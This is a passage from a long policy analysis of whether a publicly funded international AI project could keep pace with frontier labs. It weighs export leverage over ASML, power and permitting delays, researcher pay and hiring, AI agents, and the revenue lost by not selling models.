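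A ban on chip exports would hurt the project immediately, but withholding ASML's machines would work much more slowly because TSMC would keep making chips with the machines it already has. Stopping maintenance and spare parts would act faster, but it would damage the factories that make the project's own chips. It would also punish Taiwan and South Korea, where ASML sells many of its EUV machines, for a decision made in Washington. ASML also depends on the United States for essential parts, including the light source that its subsidiary builds in San Diego, so the Americans could retaliate by withholding those parts.

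A recent case in the Netherlands shows how such a dispute can spread. In September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in Europe and elsewhere warned that they might have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips, and a dispute over EUV machines would involve far more money.

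Leicht calls the plan a highly risky bet. It would use up some of the coalition's best bargaining power, which the coalition could otherwise use to secure access to American models. The United States could also offer individual members data centres or exemptions from export controls in return for leaving. The threat would be credible only if the Dutch government were willing to risk ASML, one of the country's most valuable companies, for a project that several of its partners might abandon.

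## Would control of power, land and permits give the project an advantage?

Governments control much of what a data centre needs besides chips, including public land, permits and, in some countries, the power supply. With their help, a joint project could probably open its site a year or two sooner. But governments now offer much of the same help to private builders, so the project would have an advantage over its rivals only if governments reserved some of that help for it.

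### What delays a large data centre?

Securing electricity for an AI data center often takes longer than building it. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. Leicht's project would draw 5–6 gigawatts (GW), about as much as New York City uses on average, and few grids can supply that much additional power within two years.

A developer who wants a grid connection applies to the local utility or grid operator, whose engineers study whether existing lines and power plants can meet the extra demand. If they can't, the developer waits for new equipment and usually helps to pay for it. The International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 GW of projects stuck in connection queues worldwide, including power plants and batteries as well as data centres. Many requests are speculative.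 BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that when one Ohio utility made applicants commit money, the demand in its pipeline fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW.

The table gives rough waits for 2025 and 2026. The steps overlap, so the slowest one usually sets the opening date.

| Step | Typical wait | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Several years in crowded regions, up to seven in Northern Virginia | Utility or grid operator |
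| New transmission line | Four to eight years in rich countries | Grid company, national and local authorities |
| Large gas turbine | Four years or more for a new order | A few manufacturers |
| Large transformer | Two to three years | Manufacturers |
| US federal environmental review | Up to two years for the fullest kind | Federal agency |
| Land use approval | A few months to several years | City or county |

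Local opposition can stop a project at the last of these steps. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a data centre linked to Amazon, after residents objected to its use of water and power, but the developer continued the project without the city.

In its annual outlook, published in November 2026, the IEA expects these problems to continue. Its main projection is that data centre demand will reach about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 large AI sites alone have a projected capacity of around 50 GW, roughly Britain's peak demand. *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), on the Chinese financial website 东方财富网, reports that in some of the main growth markets, planned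 data centres would need more power than the whole market's current peak if developers built them all. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, adds that the IEA sees considerable strain on equipment supplies as well as on grids.

### What could governments do to speed things up?

#### Public land

The US Department of Energy owns large, guarded sites, some with high-capacity power lines left over from nuclear work. In July 2025 it chose four of them for AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It invited private companies to build there, and the Air Force later made a similar offer for land on five bases. Government scientists benefit more directly from Solstice, a planned supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips that Nvidia and Oracle are building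 with the department at Argonne National Laboratory.

Britain's AI Growth Zones combine land with government promises of faster planning decisions, earlier grid connections and, in some regions, cheaper electricity from April 2027. The first zone is at Culham, on the UK Atomic Energy Authority's land. Private companies are the main beneficiaries here too. Blackstone planned a £10 billion data centre in the North East zone, and in September 2025 OpenAI announced plans to use computing capacity there.

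#### Faster permits

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts (MW) of new power, and for the power plants and lines that serve them. Any developer with a large enough project can benefit. The order matters most on federal land, because a data centre on private land may need few federal permits. A public project on an Energy Department site could therefore save more time than a typical private builder, but so could a private company leasing land there.

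The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates America's interstate grid, has tried to shorten the connection queue. In June 2026 it told six regional grid operators to justify or revise their rules for new users of 50 MW or more (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). FERC wants them to finish studies in 60 to 90 days, demand larger deposits as applications advance, and consider a data centre together with the new power plant that will supply it. Wilson and Li expect shorter queues in the long term but little immediate effect. All large users would benefit, including factories.

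FERC also encourages non-firm service, under which a customer connects sooner but accepts less power when the grid is short. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, expects this to speed up access in PJM, the grid region that includes Northern Virginia. Non-firm service might suit a joint project well, because a project with no customers could save its work and pause training for a few hours. Private labs can't easily switch off services that customers are using, but they can pause work at sites they use only for training.

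#### Emergency electricity orders

The US energy secretary can order power plants to run during an emergency. In May 2025, shortly before the Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Energy Department ordered it to stay open for 90 days, then renewed the order several times. The electricity went to the regional grid, so no single data centre got priority, and the region's customers shared the cost.

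An order like this could keep an old plant running until a new one is ready, but a project would struggle to plan a multi-year build around an order that the government renews every 90 days. In a shortage, officials may also prefer to cut power to data centres. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut off large new users before households lose power.

#### State-owned utilities

A government that owns a utility can help the project without declaring an emergency. In February 2025, EDF, which the French state owns, offered developers four sites with existing grid connections totalling about 2 GW. It chose OpCore, a private data-centre company, for the Montereau site. EDF considers price in its tender, as BloombergNEF notes. So a joint project might have to outbid private companies for public land unless the French government told EDF to reserve a site.

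The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority supplied power for wartime uranium production at Oak Ridge. In November 2024 it also approved 150 MW for a private lab, xAI, to run its first Colossus data centre in Memphis.

China has the most direct control, because state companies own almost all of the grid and most large power plants. In 2025 provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. This helped ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, as well as Chinese chipmakers. But cheap power can't make up for a shortage of good chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

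#### Eminent domain

Eminent domain is a government's power to take private land for public use if it pays the owner. In 1942 the US Army took about 59,000 acres around Oak Ridge for the Manhattan Project and gave some families only weeks to leave. A joint AI project would need far less land, and could usually buy it. Eminent domain would help more with new transmission lines, because one unwilling owner can block a long route, but American utilities can often use it for lines that serve private data centres too.

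### Could a national project find enough power?

Berg and Ho thought control of power, land and permits would give the project an advantage. They estimated that their imagined US project, with 27 million H100 equivalents, would draw 7.4 GW. This assumed AI hardware would become 40% more energy-efficient each year and included an extra 10% for cooling and other needs. Companies planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, enough to supply the project at a cost of about $8 billion. Past power plants of more than 3 GW had taken about five years to build, but Berg and Ho expected government backing to shorten this, partly by putting the project's orders first.

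Berg and Ho's estimate of the power needed is probably too low. Epoch AI's later example for OpenAI, 12 GW for roughly 20 million H100 equivalents, implies about 16 GW for 27 million. Leicht's figures imply 18–22 GW. Part of the difference may be that Berg and Ho seem to have assumed that chips running at 40% of peak speed draw only 40% of their maximum power, although they still draw much of it.

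Even 7.4 GW might take more turbines than Berg and Ho allowed. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* calculates that a data centre running on its own gas plant needs generating capacity 30–70% above its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. A 7.4 GW project would then need 9.6–12.6 GW of capacity, more than all the new gas plants in their plan. Connecting to the grid would reduce the need for spare turbines but bring back the wait for a connection. Turbines have also become harder to get, since orders rose by 70% in 2025.

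The largest sites of late 2026 are much smaller. At the same power per chip, the 1.4 million H100 equivalents that SpaceX is aiming for at Colossus 2 would draw roughly 1 GW. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at one site doubles every 10 months. Starting from 1 GW, the record would pass 7.4 GW in 2029 and 16 GW in 2030, well after Berg and Ho's target of late 2027. A project could spread its chips over several sites, as private labs do, but at 16 GW it would still need about a third as much power as the 50 GW planned for the IEA's 93 sites.

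Berg and Ho note that much of the new gas power was already intended for data centres. A project separate from the private companies would have to outbid those data centres or ask the government to move them down the queue.

Leicht's project needs much less. If it used 5–6 GW all year, it would consume 44–53 terawatt-hours. France alone exported a net 89 terawatt-hours in 2024. A coalition that included France could probably supply the project, but the countries that now buy French power might have to pay more for electricity from elsewhere. Some of those countries, such as Germany, would probably be in the coalition too.

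### What would opening a year or two sooner be worth?

The earlier estimates for Leicht's lab assumed a two-year build, but an ordinary wait for a grid connection could extend this to four years. The table keeps the same budget and prices and shows the lab's compute on opening day as a share of the leader's research compute.

| Leader's growth per year | Opens after 4 years | After 3 years | After 2 years | After 1 year |
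|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2% | 7% | 23% | 71% |
| 3 times | 8% | 18% | 41% | 94% |
| 2 times | 39% | 60% | 92% | 142% |

Each year saved multiplies the lab's share by about 3.1, 2.3 or 1.5, depending on how fast the leader grows. The growth rate in the first row is unlikely to last four years, and a power shortage would slow the leader.

Cutting the wait from four years to two could keep the project from falling hopelessly behind, but in every row it would still open with less compute than the leader. It would open with a lead only if it could start within a year and the leader's compute only doubled. Starting that soon might be possible on a public site with a suitable building and spare power. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months. The project would also need its chips by then, perhaps through priority-rated orders, and most of its budget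 at the start.

### Would governments keep these advantages for the project?

If private labs also get power two years sooner, both they and the project would move forward together in the table, so the project would gain little on them. The leader might even grow faster than before. Governments have good reasons to help private builders, who bring their own money and can start now. A joint project may spend years negotiating its treaty, and a minister who kept a public site empty for it would turn away investment and jobs in the meantime.

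Some governments already ration grid connections by purpose, which would make it easier to favour a joint project. BloombergNEF finds that data centres seeking a connection in Singapore must meet national strategic goals, while Spain ranks applications by sustainability and Germany gives more weight to how ready a project is. A coalition government could add membership of the joint project to its criteria. This would be harder in the United States, where federal law forbids undue discrimination between users of the interstate grid. FERC has also directed the markets to protect existing deals, so a latecomer couldn't easily claim power that a utility had already promised to Amazon.

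Reserving power would also do little to slow rivals elsewhere. Chips are sold on a world market, so OpenAI can't buy a chip that goes to the project, but electricity is mostly used in the region where it is generated. If France gave its best sites to a European project, OpenAI would lose a possible location there, but its power supply in Texas would be unaffected. Only the United States could withhold the power that most frontier labs depend on, and it would be withholding it from some of its most valuable companies.

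Private builders can also avoid the grid queue by generating their own electricity. BloombergNEF describes developers planning gas plants beside their data centres because opening early earns them so much. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of this on-site gas power worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. Developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American projects it tracked, and the turbine shortage may make on-site power no faster than a grid connection. Still, a government that wanted to reserve power for its project would have to restrict private gas plants as well as grid connections.

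A national government may not have the authority to do this. In the United States, as Wilson and Li explain, states regulate retail electricity sales, local distribution and the siting of power plants. FERC avoided a direct confrontation by giving instructions only to grid operators it already regulated. Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) reports that this approach protects FERC for now from lawsuits over the extent of its authority. An order that put one federal project ahead of everyone else would be much easier to challenge. Utilities' interests can also conflict with those of data centre developers. In August 2026, Utility Dive reported that Microsoft was disputing the terms for supplying power to its planned data centres in Wisconsin, and that another developer had accused an Illinois utility of using monopoly power to block its site.

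Voters may object more strongly than utilities. In PJM, the price that power companies receive for promising future capacity rose more than ninefold in the auction for 2025–26, and the region's independent monitor blamed data centres for much of the increase. In November 2025, Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility commission after campaigning on electricity bills. But the IEA points out that data centres can lower prices where a region has spare capacity, because a large, steady customer shares the fixed costs of the grid.

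A joint project could reduce opposition by choosing places with spare power and paying for any new power lines. But if it took priority during a power shortage, governments would have to defend putting their own computers ahead of homes and factories. Governments would also find local anger harder to escape than a private company, which can look for another town, because at the next election ministers would have to face the voters whose bills the project had raised.

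## Could the project hire the people who build frontier models?

The project could probably hire enough of these researchers if it were free to pay like a company. They earn several times what most public bodies pay, and governments can't order them to join the way they can order a chipmaker to serve the project first. Hiring them would probably cost much less than the project's computing. The project might still lack the AI agents that now do much of a frontier lab's work.

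### How large is the pay gap?

Frontier labs pay their staff largely in shares. According to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (DoNews, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, Anthropic's 5,300 employees cost it over $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $1.1 billion in shares. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the average at $106,920 per employee a month, or about $1.28 million a year. Roughly $830,000 of that yearly figure is shares, and the rest is salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll tax. The average includes sales and office staff, so researchers probably get more.

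The table compares this with public pay. Figures for the public bodies are approximate, and the conversions assume $1.14 to the euro, $1.30 to the pound and $1.20 to the Swiss franc.

| Employer | Salary per year | Shares and other extras |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies, ordinary scale | Up to $197,000 | No shares |
| US federal agencies, critical posts | Up to $253,000, or more if the president approves | No shares |
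| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff | £65,000–145,000 ($85,000–190,000) | No shares, but a generous pension |
| EU AI Office, technology specialists | €50,000–100,000 ($57,000–114,000) | No shares, but allowances and low EU tax |
| CERN, scientists and engineers | CHF 80,000–130,000 ($96,000–156,000) | No shares, but no national income tax |
| Anthropic, senior software engineers | $320,000–405,000 | Shares on top |
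| Anthropic, average cost of all staff | $450,000, including benefits and payroll tax | $830,000 in shares |
| Meta, largest offers since 2025 | Not reported separately | Total packages of $250 million to over $1 billion, over several years |

The salaries for Anthropic's engineers come from *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). The highest technical salary at the UK institute is about 40% of Anthropic's average staff cost excluding shares, and about 15% including them. A public body that doubled its salaries would still pay far less than Anthropic does once shares are included.

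A joint project could match Meta's pay and still lack a critical mass of leading researchers. Meta began recruiting aggressively in mid-2025, after its models had fallen behind, and reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher $250 million over four years. Kabir reports that another recruit, whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion, left after a year. In their blueprint for a middle-power partnership, Abecassis and colleagues argue that Meta struggled partly because it lacked that critical mass. A year of very high offers hasn't clearly fixed this, and Leicht describes Meta's lab as still troubled by infighting.

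### Why do shares keep people in place?

Labs usually grant shares that vest, meaning employees come to own them gradually, often over four years. Anyone who leaves early gives up the rest. An engineer who received $4 million of shares and left after one year would keep $1 million and lose $3 million. If the share price had tripled by then, those lost shares would be worth $9 million, and a new employer would have to offer that much to make up the loss.

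At a private company, even vested shares can be hard to sell, so staff have another reason to wait. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 largely removed that reason for its employees. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, values their combined equity at $232 billion, or an average of about $44 million each. Stakes vary widely, and at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*.

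Most Anthropic employees can't sell all their shares yet. *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that eligible staff could sell at most 10% of their holdings on the first day. Most others must set up a trading plan and wait 60 days before selling. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists further share releases for all kinds of holders in December, January and February, then more over the following year. Many employees should therefore be able to sell a good part of their vested shares by the time EFAI starts work in the second quarter of 2027.

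The listing makes it easier for Anthropic staff to accept a public salary. Someone who has just sold $20 million of shares can afford a pay cut that would have been a much bigger sacrifice a year earlier. But a pay rise also means less to that person, and any unvested shares still give them a reason to stay. The cost of replacing those shares could also change quickly, since Anthropic's stock started trading at $111.50 and had fallen to $88.30 by the close on 20 November, according to MarketWatch.

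It is too soon to know how many people will leave. Wealth advisers told reporters that Anthropic staff are very confident in the company but want to turn shares into cash quickly, according to 虎嗅网. Older evidence suggests that some will go. In 2015 the economist Shai Bernstein compared technology companies that went public with similar ones that filed to do so and then withdrew, and found that those that listed lost more of their skilled inventors. Many inventors who leave a newly listed company go to start-ups or other firms, so a joint project would have to compete with those too.

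### Can governments get around their own pay limits?

One way to hire them is to have a contractor run the laboratory. The US Department of Energy owns Los Alamos National Laboratory, but a company formed by Battelle, Texas A&M University and the University of California runs it and employs the staff. The staff aren't civil servants, so the federal pay scale doesn't apply to them. In 2025, the government capped the pay it would reimburse at $671,000 per contractor employee, though agency heads can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers. That would cover a senior engineer's salary at Anthropic, but not the shares they also receive.

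Special pay authorities let agencies pay above the normal scale for hard-to-fill jobs. American agencies can use critical pay for posts that need exceptional expertise, but the law allows only 800 such posts across the government. The UK institute reaches £145,000 by adding a technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay. Both methods can help recruit a small team of evaluators, but neither comes close to what a lab with 3,000 technical staff would need.

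Secondments avoid the pay scale because the original employer keeps paying the salary. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and some non-profits lend staff to federal agencies, usually for up to two years at a time, but it excludes companies. The Pentagon has a separate exchange scheme for company employees. A lab might lend someone to help with safety testing, but it would be unlikely to lend its best researchers to a project meant to displace it. A seconded researcher who still owned shares in the lab would also have a conflict of interest. American law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their finances, so a permanent recruit with shares in the lab might also have to sell them or get a waiver.

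A publicly owned company would have the most freedom. Leicht wants the project to work like a private company, with government envoys kept apart from its technical work. Such a company could set its own salaries unless its owners imposed limits, as France did in 2012 when it capped pay for the heads of state-owned companies at €450,000. It could also offer staff a share of its future value, and Leicht suggests selling part of the company to investors if it succeeds. But recruits would know that governments might delay or block the sale. Ministers would also have to defend paying some researchers $8 million a year out of public funds.

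Under Forethought's plan, existing labs would work as contractors, so their staff could keep their jobs and shares. This is probably the easiest way to assemble an experienced team, but it would make a European coalition lab dependent on the companies it was trying to overtake.

### What would the staff cost?

Leicht estimates that staff would cost about $65 billion over four years, or 13% of his project's budget. He presents this as speculative and claims only the right order of magnitude. The next table provides a check on the estimate.

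| Group | Leicht's estimate ($bn) | Recalculated ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 founders | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 150 senior researchers | 10 | 3–5 |
| 3,000 technical staff | 40 | 15–40 |
| Replacing shares that recruits give up | At least 10 | 10–35 |
| Total | About 65 | 31–82 |

The second row contains an error. Leicht would pay each senior researcher $5–8 million a year, which for 150 people over four years comes to $3–4.8 billion. Spending $10 billion would mean paying each of them nearly $17 million a year.

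His figure for the 3,000 technical staff works out to $3.3 million a year per person, more than two and a half times Anthropic's average cost. He argues that the project must pay in cash what labs pay in shares, because its shares would be much less attractive. But Anthropic's average includes the accounting value of its shares, and paying the project's staff that average would cost only $15 billion. The higher figure makes sense if recruits also expect compensation for the chance that Anthropic's shares will rise in value.

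Replacing unvested shares is the least certain cost. Leicht's $10 billion comes to about $3 million per recruit, which might be enough for people who joined a lab recently or come from a university. If each recruit instead gave up $11 million in unvested shares, a quarter of the average Anthropic employee's equity, the cost would be $35 billion. The quarter is an assumption because the reported total doesn't show how much has vested.

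Leicht's total is therefore plausible even though one of its parts is wrong. The project could also save money by hiring fewer people from Anthropic and more from labs whose shares have risen less. But even the lowest total averages about $8 billion a year, and the European coalition lab has only $11–13 billion a year for everything. The lab would need to hire far fewer people, or pay them far less, to have much left for chips.

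Recruiting 3,000 people quickly is possible. Anthropic's workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, adding more than 4,000 people in 21 months. But Anthropic could offer them shares in a fast-growing company, and a new public project hiring at that rate would probably drive up researchers' pay everywhere.

Leicht would begin by recruiting a few respected leaders, because researchers choose a lab partly for the judgement of the people who run it. He would also spend $25 billion, separate from the staff budget, to buy roughly half of the middle powers' AI industry, including teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere. But he would not build the project around those companies, because he thinks top researchers believe they have failed to reach the frontier.

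Former lab employees would also bring knowledge of unpublished methods. Leicht calls this kind of hiring a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage and thinks it already keeps American labs close in capability. He expects it to work less well as labs divide secrets among smaller teams. The project would therefore gain more from hiring a given researcher in 2027 than in 2029.

### Are the best researchers already outside the United States?

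Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about recruiting because, by their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or currently work in countries other than the United States and China. They suggest that a partnership with an inspiring mission and good salaries could "call home" a large proportion of these researchers, perhaps a majority.

The blueprint uses a list of the 100 most-cited people on Google Scholar who gave "machine learning" as an interest in October 2025. Researchers could count toward the 87 through either their birthplace or their workplace. A Canadian who has spent 20 years at Google in California counts, and so does an American professor at Oxford. Researchers from India or Russia also count, although neither country is a likely member of the coalition. The blueprint doesn't separate these groups, so the 87 could include many people who would have to leave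 a well-paid American job.

Being born abroad doesn't make someone likely to return. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, had eight authors, six of them born outside the United States, but all eight were at Google when they wrote it. Two of them later helped found companies in middle powers, Cohere in Toronto and Sakana AI in Tokyo. Georgetown University researchers found in 2019 that more than 80% of foreign students who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed to work there. Some of those who stayed might move for a well-funded project at home, particularly if American visa rules became stricter, but the count of 87 doesn't measure how many would.

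Citations are also a poor guide to who can build a frontier model. They accumulate over a career, so they favour older researchers. Labs now keep much of their best work secret, so someone who knows how to keep 100,000 chips running through a months-long training run may have published very little.

Two of the most famous researchers have already founded organisations with ties to middle powers. Yoshua Bengio runs LawZero from Montreal, and Yann LeCun left Meta to start Ami in Paris. But both are looking for alternatives to today's language models rather than building larger ones.

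Location may be less of an obstacle than the 87-of-100 claim suggests. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and several American labs have offices in London, Paris or Zurich. A project in one of those cities could recruit frontier researchers without asking them to move, though it would still have to match the pay at nearby labs.

Governments could in theory use force as well as persuasion. Forethought lists threats that other countries could make to bring the United States into an international project, including a ban on their citizens working for American AI projects. Some might well respond by applying for American citizenship, and few democracies would want to enforce the ban.

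### Could a mission replace high pay?

Some scientists accept less money for work they prefer. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern studied biologists who had several job offers at once and compared the offers each person received. Companies that let their scientists do and publish research offered about 25% less than those that didn't. Sauermann and Roach later surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates and found that most wanted to publish, but they varied widely in how much pay they would give up to do so.

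If the project spent 25% less per employee than Anthropic's average, it would still pay $960,000 a year for each one. A researcher who took the UK institute's top salary would accept a pay cut of about 85%. Some people will do that, but the choices biologists make between ordinary company jobs are weak evidence of how many.

A project that wanted a long lead would also struggle to offer researchers the freedom to publish. EFAI can attract people with open science, whereas Forethought's project would need very strict security. Forethought expects staff to find the security rules burdensome, but thinks the best American researchers would be more willing to join and to accept the rules if several countries ran the project rather than the US government alone.

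The UK institute is the best evidence that a public body can recruit from frontier labs. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. It now has more than 100 technical staff. They can test models before release, work closely with the security services and influence government policy, opportunities few private employers can offer. It is less clear how long they stay, and an institute that tests models needs far fewer people than a project that trains them.

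Labs also compete for staff on mission. Fore reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly worries that the money attracts people who care less about the company's purpose. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar tension between committed staff and newcomers drawn by the listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes special shares that give employees a limited vote in how the company runs.

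Employees can use high pay to serve a mission by giving it away. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme that matches their donations of shares, according to 虎嗅网. An employee who plans to give away $10 million may see a low-paid public job as a loss for the causes they support.

The people who care most about the risks may not want to build frontier AI anywhere. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned over AI risk in September 2026, after three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. He had the skills a joint project would need, but he left the industry. Someone like him might join a project that promised to slow down once it led, but probably not one that promised to catch up with OpenAI.

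Compute may be a stronger attraction. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that the researchers Meta was recruiting wanted few people to manage and as many chips as possible. Abecassis and colleagues would likewise offer researchers frontier-scale machines and adequate pay alongside the mission. Leicht would rent chips so that recruits had more research compute from the first day than at a major lab. This would be expensive, but some of the people it attracted might accept less than Meta pays.

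### Will AI agents make hiring less important?

AI agents already do much of the work at frontier labs, and Leicht expects them to outnumber human workers there in 2027. He describes agents that write and run code, communicate findings and fill out forms, while people mostly come up with ideas and attend meetings. However, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

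Evidence on whether AI can do the research itself is mixed. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. Agents have done well on problems where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had Anthropic's agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, and the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

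The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and notes Anthropic's warning that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

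If agents take over most of the work, a project might need a few hundred exceptional people rather than 3,000, and could pay them almost anything. But labs would have better agents. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff and unreleased agents that multiply their output by six. A project with 3,000 staff and public agents that multiply their output by three would have 60% of the lab's staff and produce 30% of its output.

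The project would also depend on its rivals for those agents until it had trained its own. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models, and others could do the same. He budgets $3 billion for foreign agents over the first 18 months. He hopes that OpenAI might agree to a large contract, or that labs would let the project run their agents on the project's chips. The US government could still cut off access, as it did with foreign access to Fable 5.

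Open-weight models offer some protection, because nobody can withdraw a model that the project has already downloaded. The best of them are only a few months behind public closed models, so the project could start with capable agents. But they are further behind the labs' unreleased models, and many of the strongest are Chinese, which could worry a coalition that wanted to keep its research secure.

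Agents need compute as well, and the project would have to split its chips between running them and testing their ideas. A lab with more chips could do more of both. If the AI Futures Project is right, agents could match the best human researchers before a project founded in 2027 had finished hiring, and a shortage of chips would then limit the project more than a shortage of people.

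## What would the project lose by not selling its models?

A project that sold nothing would lose income, which can grow as its models improve, and information about where those models fail. It could replace much of the information fairly cheaply, but only governments could replace the income. In return, it could use nearly all its chips for research.

The customers who pay the most are often not the ones who supply the most training data. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, but they train on many consumers' conversations unless those users opt out. A project could therefore give up the revenue and still get much of the data.

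### What do the labs earn from their models?

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, takes these figures from the company's amended prospectus. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it rented $5 billion of expensive compute at short notice and spent $2 billion matching employees' donations. Its operating cash flow was still positive, at $6.6 billion for the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra, which researches private companies.

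Much of the growth comes from existing customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. But the five largest customers account for about a quarter of revenue (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), so losing even one could hurt revenue.

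OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing, at least for now. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations. Landymore (2026) adds in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, and that OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion.

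### How do sales pay for the next training run?

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.3 billion on compute and earned only $1.2 billion, so investors covered the difference. A year later it spent $8.9 billion and earned $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Customers now pay for the compute and contribute to other costs. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

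Sales also help a lab to commit money it hasn't earned yet. A data centre owner who signs a ten-year lease wants evidence that the tenant can keep paying. By November 2026, Anthropic had commitments of $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Yicai's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic is relying on further growth, or on investors, to pay for staff and other costs.

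Shareholders pay for profits they expect years from now. Landymore reports that they valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so the company could raise more than a year's revenue in its November listing by selling a stake of about 5%.

Weak sales can also make it harder for a lab to raise money. OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both its target and its valuation. But a rich lab can survive weak sales for some time. A source told Fortune that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last almost three years at the $45 billion it expects to burn in 2026.

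A government can borrow without selling anything, usually at a lower interest rate than a lab pays. Without sales, its project would not lose funding if one model was unpopular, but it would also not automatically get more money after building a good one.

### Would a lab's revenue outgrow a fixed grant?

The table compares spending on research compute over four years, in billions of dollars. The private lab starts with revenue of $68 billion a year, Anthropic's third-quarter rate. It spends 58% of revenue on compute, as Anthropic did that quarter, and uses half of that compute for research (an assumption, since Anthropic doesn't publish the split). Leicht's lab spends $300 billion on compute over the four years. The European coalition lab spends its whole budget, $12 billion a year, on compute, including in a fourth year that its backers have not proposed. Neither project has customers,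 so all their compute goes to research.

| Developer | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private lab, flat revenue | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 79 |
| Private lab, revenue grows 50% a year | 20 | 30 | 44 | 67 | 160 |
| Private lab, revenue doubles each year | 20 | 39 | 79 | 158 | 296 |
| Leicht's lab | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 300 |
| European coalition lab | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |

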